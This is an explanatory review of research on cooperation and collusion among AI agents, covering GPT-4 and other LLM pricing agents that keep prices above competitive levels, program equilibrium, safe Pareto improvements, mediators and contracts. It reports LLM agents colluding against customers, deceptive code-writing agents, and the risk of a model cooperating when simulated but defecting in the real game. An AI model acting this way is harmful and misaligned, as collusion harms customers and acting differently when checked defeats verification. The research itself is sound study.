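If these are the only two prices available, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the lower price is defection. When the firms move from low prices to high ones, they gain 22.9 and their customers lose 38.8.

If social welfare counts only the firms, the highest possible total is 67.5, and competition causes a welfare loss of 22.9. If it also counts customers, the highest total is 117.6, which requires a price equal to the cost of 1. The welfare loss is then 1.5 under competition and 17.4 under collusion. The interests of firms and customers also conflicted in the quantity game, where firms that understated their costs hurt each other but helped their customers.

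Lower prices aren't always better in the long run, because firms also have to cover fixed costs such as research and equipment, which the table leaves out.

### How algorithms learn to keep prices high

Firms usually collude by agreeing on prices. In algorithmic collusion, learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that Q-learning algorithms can do this in the market described above. The algorithms could communicate only through their prices. They learned to respond to a price cut with low prices of their own, then gradually return to high ones.

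The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* used a simpler market. Sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, as long as the price is no more than 4. Production costs nothing. If both sellers charge 4, they earn 120 each, and if both charge 1, they earn 30 each. If one charges 3 while the other charges 4, the cheaper seller earns 180 and the other earns nothing.

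Two Q-learning algorithms, which again base each move on the previous round, could learn to collude as follows:

1. They start by trying prices at random. Undercutting pays, so prices fall.
2. Once both charge 1, there is little left to gain from another cut. Now and then both happen to try 4 in the same round and earn 120 instead of 30, so they learn to return to 4 after a round in which both charged 1.
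3. An algorithm that stays at 4 while its rival undercuts it earns nothing, so it learns to respond to a cut by charging 1.
4. This response makes undercutting unprofitable. With a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting and then spending a round at 1 is worth 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5. Staying at 4 for both rounds is worth 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234.

The algorithm in the experiment learned win-stay-lose-shift, as some algorithms did in the plain dilemma. Here it charges 4 after rounds when both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1, and charges 1 otherwise. This makes undercutting unprofitable if the discount factor is at least 2/3.

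Some economists doubted that this would matter in practice, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it.

### Language models that need no training

Language models remove the first of these obstacles. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the market from the table. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

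The researchers compared two versions of the prompt. In one, they added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they suggested trying aggressive prices and noted that undercutting usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, prices averaged 1.69 and profits averaged 28.6 per firm. The first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the maximum.

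The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by about as much.

When agents with different prompts competed, the one with the undercutting prompt earned more. The choice of prompt could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for sellers, if an undercutting agent also earns more against a cautious agent than another cautious agent does.

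The result also holds for a newer model than GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Prices averaged 1.79 and profits 27.2 per firm, both roughly halfway between their competitive and monopoly levels. If every agent had charged 1.79 in every round, customers would have lost 28 of the 71.5 they gain under competition. Variation in prices can only make this loss smaller, because customers can buy more at the lower prices.

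Not every model colludes as much. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, prices averaged below the competitive level. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) found that automatically rewriting the agents' instructions can make collusion steadier, although it hardly changed total profits.

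Collusion also depends on which agents meet. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
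| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A difference in size between the models barely mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The prompt set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. A vaguer instruction may not be enough to change the price. When Fish and colleagues told agents only that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69.

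### People who choose an agent's rules

Many online sellers use simpler software that follows if-then rules. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, paired 966 people and had each design such a rule. A rule specified a starting price and how to respond to winning or losing the last sale. The two rules in a pair then competed for 50 rounds at prices from 2 to 10, and the lower-priced seller sold one unit per round. Participants could revise their rules only between games, so each game was an agent-choice game.

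The average price was 3.43 when participants had no help. It rose to 4.13 when they saw a warning about price wars, and to 5.28 when they also saw a recommendation to use tit for tat with a starting price of 10 and could select it with one click. Only 40% of the rules in this last group were a form of tit for tat. A neutral chatbot adviser made no significant difference.

Part of the increase came from both sellers seeing the same advice. When the researchers matched rules from the one-click group with rules from people who had no help, the price was only 0.63 higher than when neither seller had help. A software provider can therefore raise prices more by serving competing sellers than by serving only one of them. It may want to raise prices if it earns a share of sales or if profitable sellers keep subscribing.

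Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models design the rules. Llama 3.3 chose lower prices than people did, but models that reasoned at length often chose tit for tat with a high starting price. In 15 pairs where both models used extended reasoning, the average price was 5.20. In the public goods experiment described earlier, reasoning models often kept their tokens for themselves. In the pricing experiment, with only two players and rules that allowed retaliation, extended reasoning was associated with more cooperation, at customers' expense.

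### A collusive algorithm that lowered prices

All of these agents had full control of prices once play began. The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* let people decide whether to use an agent. It assigned 100 people to each of three conditions. In the first, they set prices themselves. In the second, they could hand over a whole game to the win-stay-lose-shift algorithm, and in the third, they could ask for its recommendations and override them. Everyone played five games, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round, and changed partners between games.

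Participants had good reason to expect the algorithm to raise profits, because they had practised against it and those who could use it saw how it had performed in an earlier experiment. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the game and condition, and more did so when they could override it.

| | Price, first game | Price, last game | Sellers' profit, last game | Customers' gain, last game |
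|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No algorithm** | 2.52 | 3.12 | 187 | 53 |
| **Full delegation** | 3.16 | 2.72 | 163 | 77 |
| **Recommendations** | 2.09 | 2.22 | 133 | 107 |

The last two columns are totals per round, calculated from the prices. Full delegation raised prices at first, but by the last game both groups with access to the algorithm had lower prices than the group without it.

Under full delegation, this wasn't because the algorithm was a bad choice on average. A seller's average profit per round was:

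| | Other delegates | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller delegates** | 120.0 | 57.5 |
| **Seller doesn't** | 95.2 | 50.3 |

Sellers earned more by delegating in both cases, and they earned the most when both delegated. On these averages, the choice to delegate was the opposite of a prisoner's dilemma. But many people who faced the algorithm undercut it, charged 1 in the next round so that it would return to its high price, and then undercut it again.

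This cycle earns the undercutter an average of (180 + 30)/2 = 105 points per round, less than the 120 from cooperating, and leaves the delegator with 15. Undercutters gave up 15 points per round to reduce the other seller's earnings by 105. The researchers attribute this to a desire to beat the opponent, since participants had plenty of opportunity to learn that undercutting earned them less. The cycle appeared in 44 of 127 markets with one delegator. Delegators who were undercut had reason to stop delegating, and fewer people delegated in later games.

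Recommendations failed for another reason. After a price cut, the algorithm recommends 1 until both sellers charge 1 in the same round, which should take only one round. But participants often charged more, so the algorithm kept recommending 1. These phases of recommending 1 lasted 1.9 rounds on average and up to 21. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants often charged less. Meanwhile, people without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high.

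Some evidence from real markets suggests that one-sided adoption has little effect. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors used it.

### How many human sellers it takes

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* examines how far prices must fall when people replace some of the agents. In its model, N sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, production is free, and the cheapest seller gets the whole market. The agents' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game and can keep the price at 1. A person who replaces an agent has low regret, meaning that no fixed price would have earned them much more.

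Suppose the person replaces the agent that earns the least. The sellers' combined profit is at most 1, so the lowest earner made at most 1/N. The agents' strategies were an equilibrium, so this agent could not have earned more by switching to human pricing. The person therefore also earns at most about 1/N.

This limits what the other sellers can charge. A fixed price of p wins whenever all the others charge more than p. If that happened in more than 1/(Np) of rounds, the person could earn more than 1/N by always charging p. Adding up this limit over all possible prices gives

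average price ≤ 1/N + ∫ 1/(Np) dp = (1 + ln N)/N,

where the integral runs from 1/N to 1. The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. It is slightly looser, but still of the same order, if the person replaces any other agent with a profit no higher than the median.

With M human sellers, the highest possible average price is M/e^(M−1), whichever agents they replace and whatever the remaining agents do. This maximum is 0.74 with two human sellers, 0.41 with three and 0.09 with five.

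Prices can stay high in three situations:

- **There are few sellers.** One person in a market of two may lower the price by only 15%.
- **The person replaces the highest earner.** Threats among the other agents may already keep them from competing with this seller, so nothing has to change when a person takes over.
- **The agents adapt.** If they recognise the person and settle on new strategies, they can keep the price close to 1 however many sellers there are.

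The last exception may matter most for language models, which can change their prices in response to a new rival without further training. But the theorem shows only that adaptive agents could keep prices high. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents with the cautious prompt charged less against an undercutting agent than against another cautious one.

People may also lower prices more than the model requires. The delegation experiment had only two sellers, but many people gave up profit to get ahead of the algorithm's user. A low-regret seller would eventually stop doing that.

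### When a remedy should make agents defect

When customers are counted, more cooperation between pricing agents can be a worse outcome. In the market with prices of 1.473 and 1.925, making the agents better at cooperating would raise the sellers' total from 44.6 to 67.5 but lower the combined total for sellers and customers from 116.1 to 100.2. Collusion would be the better outcome only if a point for a customer counted for less than 59% of a point for a seller.

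A remedy can also work by making cooperation less attractive. Garra deducted a penalty from the agents' profits that grew with past overcharging. With the first prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51. At steady prices, this would reduce the sellers' combined profit before penalties from 62 to 47, but raise customers' gain from 48 to 68 and the total from 111 to 116. A warning in the prompt lowered the price less, to 1.58. A test that scored agents by how often they cooperated, or by their principals' profits, would therefore rank the penalty below the warning. Garra ran each version only seven times, so these figures are rough.

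A total that includes customers doesn't always show what the agents' cooperation costs them. In the delegation experiment, all sixty customers buy at any price up to 4, so sellers and customers share 240 points whether the price is 1 or 4. Collusion then causes no welfare loss, even though the sellers get all 240 points at a price of 4. Showing the cost to customers in such a market requires reporting their share and the sellers' share separately.

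## Agents that condition on each other's code or commitments

A person who promises to cooperate can still change their mind, and nobody can check what they intend. A program's owner can let the other side read its code and, before play begins, give up the power to change it. If A and B both do this, each can send an agent whose move depends on the other agent's code. Such a conditional commitment can remove the dilemma even if the agents meet only once and each serves only its own principal.

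A program game is an agent-choice game in which the agents can read each other's code. Each principal submits a computer program, which receives the other principal's program as input and chooses a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of this game.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program appeared in at least four works between 1984 and 2004, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* recounts. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. Suppose B submits this program in the standard dilemma. A then has these options:

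| A's program | A's move | B's move | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Another program that cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Another program that defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Another program that randomises | Either | Defect | Between 0 and 1 |

There are no other possibilities, so A loses at least 2 by submitting anything else. The same goes for B, and their combined welfare loss is zero.

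Defection is still dominant in the base game, but the dominance argument holds B's move fixed while A's changes. Here, B's move depends on A's program. If A edits its program to defect, it no longer matches B's, so B's program defects too.

The copy-matching program also avoids the weakness of the caring agent, which gets 0 against a selfish one. Against a program that always defects, it defects too and gets 1, the most any program can get against that opponent. If these two programs were the only ones available, A would never do worse by choosing the copy-matching one. But two programs that always defect would still be in equilibrium, because neither principal could gain by switching alone.

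This equilibrium is fragile because the two programs' texts must match exactly. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space breaks it. Writing the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", also breaks it. Two principals who wrote their programs separately would almost certainly end up with mutual defection.

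A looser test of an opponent's code is easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

### Proving or simulating what the other program will do

A sturdier program responds to the other program's behaviour instead of the exact text of its code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

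Two such programs can cooperate even though each has to predict the other before choosing. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, which states that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself. Let the claim be that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the claim would be true. The programs can work this out from their code, so by the theorem they can prove that they both cooperate, and they do.

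This still works if the programs limit the length of the proofs they search for, as long as the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of such limited searches into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Proofs are hard to find for complicated programs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, therefore proposed a program that needs none:

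1. With a small probability e, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies the resulting move.

Without the first step, two of these programs would never finish, because A's would run B's, which would run A's, and so on. With it, each program in the chain has a chance e of ending the chain. When e is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average, and the chance of 50 or more is about 0.5%. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the move of the program it ran. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and A and B get 3 each.

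Suppose A instead submits a program that always defects. B's program cooperates with probability e, which gives A 5. Otherwise it simulates A's program, finds that it defects, and defects too, which gives A 1. A's average payoff is

5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

This is no more than 3 as long as e is at most 1/2. When e is 0.1, A gets only 1.4.

Partial defection is more tempting than full defection. If A's program cooperates with probability q, B's cooperates with probability r = e + (1 − e)q, and A averages 1 − q + 4r − qr. When e is 1/2, a program that cooperates half the time earns 3.125, compared with 3 for full cooperation, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are not in equilibrium. Full cooperation is A's best choice only if e is at most 1/3. A can't write a program that reliably cooperates in the simulation and defects in the real game, because the program receives the same input in both.

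In effect, the program plays tit for tat in simulated rounds before a single real one. The chance of another simulation, 1 − e, corresponds to the discount factor δ, so the limits of 1/2 and 1/3 on e are equivalent to the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 for δ in the repeated dilemma.

A smaller e takes more computing but gives better protection, since the program averages 1 − e against a program that always defects. It also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so its principal gets 3 points instead of the 5 it would get by defecting, but the two principals' total rises from 5 to 6.

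Unlike exact copies, these programs can come from different authors. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and several proof-searching ones cooperate with each other, while the copy-matching program defects against all of them.

Simulation is harder in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which may simulate two more. When e is 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point.

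### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result about which payoffs equilibria can produce. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the principals could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as each principal gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to keep that principal's payoff as low as possible. In the standard table, that minimum is 1.

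Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so do many unequal deals. In Oesterheld's example, player B always cooperates and player A cooperates only 60% of the time, so A averages 3.8 and B averages 1.8. B can't gain by cooperating less, because A's program would then always defect.

Suppose A submits a program that insists on this deal, and B submits one that insists on the reverse. The programs don't match, so both defect. The choice between the two programs looks like this:

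| | B accepts A's deal | B insists on B's deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on A's deal** | 3.8, 1.8 | 1, 1 |
| **A accepts B's deal** | 1, 1 | 1.8, 3.8 |

Readable code has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a bargaining problem. Each principal wants to match the other, but they disagree about which deal to match on. The welfare loss to the two principals is 0.4 if they agree on either deal and 4 if they don't.

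These totals also leave out everyone except A and B. For example, two sellers could use copy-matching programs to charge the monopoly price even in a single round, at their customers' expense.

### Improvements that nobody has to bargain over

To agree on a deal, principals may first have to agree on what would happen without one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to the agents' instructions that principals can accept without settling that question. A safe Pareto improvement is a joint change of instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played.

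In their example, the principals are two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each sends a representative, with or without an army, to demand the desert or hold back. Bringing an army is always better for a country, because an armed side can invade an unarmed one, for payoffs of 5 and −5. With both sides armed, the payoffs are:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
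|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both make demands, there is a war. The countries can't tell in advance what their representatives will do, because there are three equilibria: one country wins the desert, the other wins it, or both representatives randomise.

The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The representatives still face the payoffs in the table, so they should play as they would have with armies. If they would have gone to war, they now clash unarmed, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes are worth the same as before.

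In the randomising equilibrium, for example, each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, so war occurs one time in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, which eliminates their welfare loss. The countries don't need to know these odds to see that the change is safe.

Without the pretended −3, unarmed representatives would act on the true payoffs and always make demands, so each country would get 1. This would be worse for a country whose representative would otherwise have won it 2. Each instruction must also apply only if the other country gives the matching one. Otherwise, Bobbesia could secretly keep its army and take the desert.

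In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides expect mutual defection without an agreement. Having both agents cooperate is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer mention as a less interesting case. But A and B could already see that mutual cooperation was better. They lacked a way to stop each other from telling an agent to defect, and a safe Pareto improvement doesn't provide one, because it depends on their already being able to make binding, conditional commitments.

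The idea is more useful for the bargaining problem that such commitments leave unsolved. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose programs that renegotiate when their original demands would be bad for both sides. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, this method leaves neither side worse off than if it had given in completely. In the table of rival deals, A and B would each get at least 1.8 after a clash instead of 1.

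Safe Pareto improvements don't exist for every game, and the principals may disagree about which one to adopt. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) found that, in randomly generated games, these improvements become more common and more valuable if the principals can also commit to paying each other.

### Language models that write and read strategies

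Until recently, nearly all of this work was theory about hand-written programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can play such games.

The researchers first checked whether models understand strategy code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. This test is easier than a program game, in which the other side's behaviour may depend on the model's own program.

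In the main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both sides, first describing a strategy in words and then turning it into Python code. In each match, the two programs played ten rounds with the standard payoffs and could read each other's code while playing. The agents then saw the results and their opponent's code and wrote new programs for the next match. The researchers did ten runs of ten matches for each pairing.

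Agents had one of three objectives. Some had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deception, while defending themselves if necessary. A third group could mislead their opponents, including through how they wrote their code.

All three types generally earned the most against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents, but deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. They report payoffs for these pairings but not how often each type cooperated.

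They also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the opponent's colour earned 1 point but took 2 points from the opponent. Agents that simply maximised their own score took over in this game.

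It isn't clear how much the readable code contributed. The programs relied on it most in the first match and much less afterwards, when many became simple variants of tit for tat. With ten rounds per match, programs could reward and punish each other without reading any code. Separating the effect of readable code from that of repeated rounds would require single-round matches or a comparison group whose programs couldn't read each other's code.

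A smaller test was closer to the case where programs don't match exactly. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. With the standard payoffs, that is an average of 2.71 to 2.86 points per side per round, compared with 3 for full cooperation. But the prompt had told both models to consider cooperating at first, so the result doesn't show that principals who give selfish instructions would get as much cooperation.

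### Checking which program is running

All of these results assume that the code A shows B is the code that A runs. If nobody can check, A can publish the copy-matching program but run one that always defects, earning 5 against an honest B, and B has the same incentive. The choice between running the published program and replacing it has the same payoffs as the choice between cooperating and defecting in the standard table, so the prisoner's dilemma returns.

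Imperfect checks can still deter cheating. Suppose B discovers a replacement before play with probability d, and defects if so. A then earns an average of 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d, by cheating an honest B, so A gains nothing by cheating if d is at least 1/2. The required probability of discovery rises with the temptation payoff.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify only afterwards. In a one-off deal, such verification deters cheating only if someone can still punish the cheater, which usually requires a third party.

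Cooper and colleagues suggest that principals could submit prompts for language models to interpret instead of ordinary programs. B would then have to know which model A is using and see A's whole prompt, since one hidden line telling the agent to defect would undo the commitment.

Principals also have good reasons to keep some instructions private. In the bicycle sale, B's instructions include the most B is willing to pay, and A's agent could use that number to push up the price. Oesterheld notes that trading firms don't want competitors to know how their algorithms work. A principal could reveal only the rule for cooperating, but someone would still have to check that the hidden instructions can't override it.

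Even partial information about each other may help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that receive only a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged as successful programs spread. The similarity scores discussed earlier are another kind of partial information.

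Large neural networks are also a problem because their code is mostly numbers that people can't easily interpret. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. B can avoid the need for proof by simulating A, but this requires running A's actual model with its actual instructions, which A may not want to hand over. The model must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real game. Otherwise it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, giving A 5 and B nothing.

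### Commitments as threats

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that better verification can also make aggressive commitments more attractive, because the other side is more likely to believe them. Suppose A commits first to a program that cooperates 34% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. B gets 1.02 by giving in and at most 1 by refusing. If B gives in, A gets 4.32, and their combined payoff is only 0.66 lower than under mutual cooperation.

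The loss is much larger if both make such a commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before learning that their demands are incompatible. In the standard dilemma, two programs with incompatible demands would both defect, for a welfare loss of 4.

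A safe Pareto improvement could make the clash less harmful, but principals might then demand more because they would lose less if bargaining failed. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects each side to accept such an improvement only if doing so doesn't lead the other to bargain harder. To verify that, a principal would need to know what the other agent would have demanded without the agreement.

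## Mediators, payments and limits on available agents

Conditional commitments work only if each principal can check what the other's agent will do. A mediator can make that check unnecessary. It is a third party that changes the options, payments, information or recommendations the principals face. But the principals have to trust the mediator, and sometimes someone has to pay for it.

### Fines and rewards

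In the standard table, an agent gains at most 2 points by defecting, so a fine of more than 2 makes cooperation dominant. A fine of 2.5 cuts the payoff from defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Both agents therefore cooperate, and neither pays the fine.

A reward of 2.5 for cooperating creates the same incentives, but the mediator has to pay it to both principals. Any reward that does this costs more than 4 in total, while ending the dilemma raises the principals' combined payoff by 4, from 2 to 6. Whoever funds the reward would therefore lose money even if they could collect the whole gain from A and B.

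When agents gain little by defecting, a small reward is enough to deter them. In the extreme dilemma from Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's proof, each agent gains 0.01 by defecting, and mutual defection leaves each principal 0.98 worse off. A reward of just over 0.01 per agent would be enough in that case.

The effect of a payment also depends on which outcomes trigger it. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) shows, for a dilemma much like the standard one, that if the mediator pays only when both agents cooperate, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium but mutual defection remains one too. In the standard table, an agent that cooperates alone would still get 0, instead of the 1 it would get by also defecting. With a payment of 2.5, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

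They solve this by also promising a payment to anyone who cooperates alone. The promise costs nothing if it works, because then nobody cooperates alone:

| Scheme in the standard table | Is mutual defection still an equilibrium? | Total paid when both cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 2.5 for defecting | No | 0 |
| Reward of 2.5 for cooperating | No | 5 |
| Reward of 2.5 only if both cooperate | Yes | 5 |
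| The same, plus 1.5 for cooperating alone | No | 5 |

A mediator can solve some problems by promising payments that it never has to make. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a mediator who can promise payments but can't fine anyone or remove options, and proves that such a mediator can make any Nash equilibrium the dominant choice without paying anything. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two principals choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose language, they get 5 and 3. If both choose the structured format, they get 3 and 5. If their choices differ, each loses 2. Suppose the mediator promises 8 to a principal who chooses language when the other chooses the structured format. Language is then the better choice for each principal whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator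 pays nothing.

This doesn't work for the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the original game. A mediator that can't impose fines has to pay for cooperation.

Fines and rewards both require the mediator to observe what the agents did. Suppose it fines half of all defectors and, by mistake, one in ten cooperators. Defecting then raises the chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 5 to deter defection. At that level, a principal whose agent always cooperates still pays an average of 0.5 in mistaken fines.

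Payments become harder to calculate when the agents make many moves. Ivanov and colleagues used a learning algorithm to set payments in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the total is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. The algorithm learned to recommend moves and pay agents for following them.

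The researchers then trained new agents from scratch under this scheme. The agents followed 80% to 90% of the recommendations, and their total from coins alone came close to the best attainable. The payments came to just over 30% of that total. A simpler scheme that spent as much but always paid out a fixed share of the total did much worse, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the learned payments were slightly too low, and the agents found ways to earn 5% to 10% more by ignoring the recommendations. Raising the payments by 10% of the total fixed this.

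### Handing over the move

A mediator can also solve the dilemma without any money, by offering to play for the principals. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied mediators of this kind in 2009. In the standard dilemma, the mediator publishes the following plan. If both principals hand over their move, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that one. Everyone remains free to play without it. A's payoffs are:

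| | B hands over | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A hands over** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A cooperates directly** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **A defects directly** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Handing over is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B also hands over. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither principal gains or loses by being the only one to hand over. The plan achieves the same result as the copy-matching program, but A and B don't have to read each other's code. It is enough that they trust the mediator to follow its plan and that neither can take back its move after handing it over.

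Carrying out the threat behind the plan hurts larger groups more. Suppose three players each keep 1 point or put it in a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If all three let the mediator decide, it contributes their points and each gets 2. If one refuses and keeps their point, and the mediator responds by keeping the other two players' points out of the pot, everyone gets 1. The mediator could contribute those two points anyway, which would give the two players 1.33 each and raise the group's total from 3 to 5. But the player who refused would then get 2.33, more than the 2 from joining in, so every player would want to refuse.

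*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) argues that mediators that punish in this way produce low welfare whenever the players are not at equilibrium. It proposes a mediator that tries to improve the payoffs of the players who delegate to it without making any of them worse off.

### Comparing the remedies on language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested several remedies on the same language models and games. One game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. The others were:

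- a traveller's dilemma with four possible prices, from $2 to $5
- a public goods game in which three players could each put 1 point into a pot that grew by half
- a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest another $4 with a second player, who quadruples the money and decides whether to share it.

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels. They tried every combination of agents three times, except in the reputation tests, where partners changed at random. Each agent made more than 8,500 decisions.

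The study compared one-off play with four kinds of remedy. In the first, the same agents met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the second, partners changed every round, but agents could see a new partner's record, with or without the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the third, agents could let a mediator choose their move.

The fourth was a contract, under which agents pay each other depending on what they do. In the standard table, A and B could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2.5. Cooperation would then be dominant, so neither would end up paying. The contract takes effect only if both sides accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that payments each side promises on its own don't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

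The agents, rather than researchers, wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each agent proposed a plan or contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and they then played under the winning one.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. Zero means the average payoff when everyone defects, and 100% means the average when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games come from converting the reported average payoffs to this scale:

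| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-off play** | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| **Reputation, longer records** | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

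In one-off play, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, while every other model defected nearly all the time. The trust game results measure welfare but not fairness, because the players' combined payoff is just as high if the second player keeps all the money.

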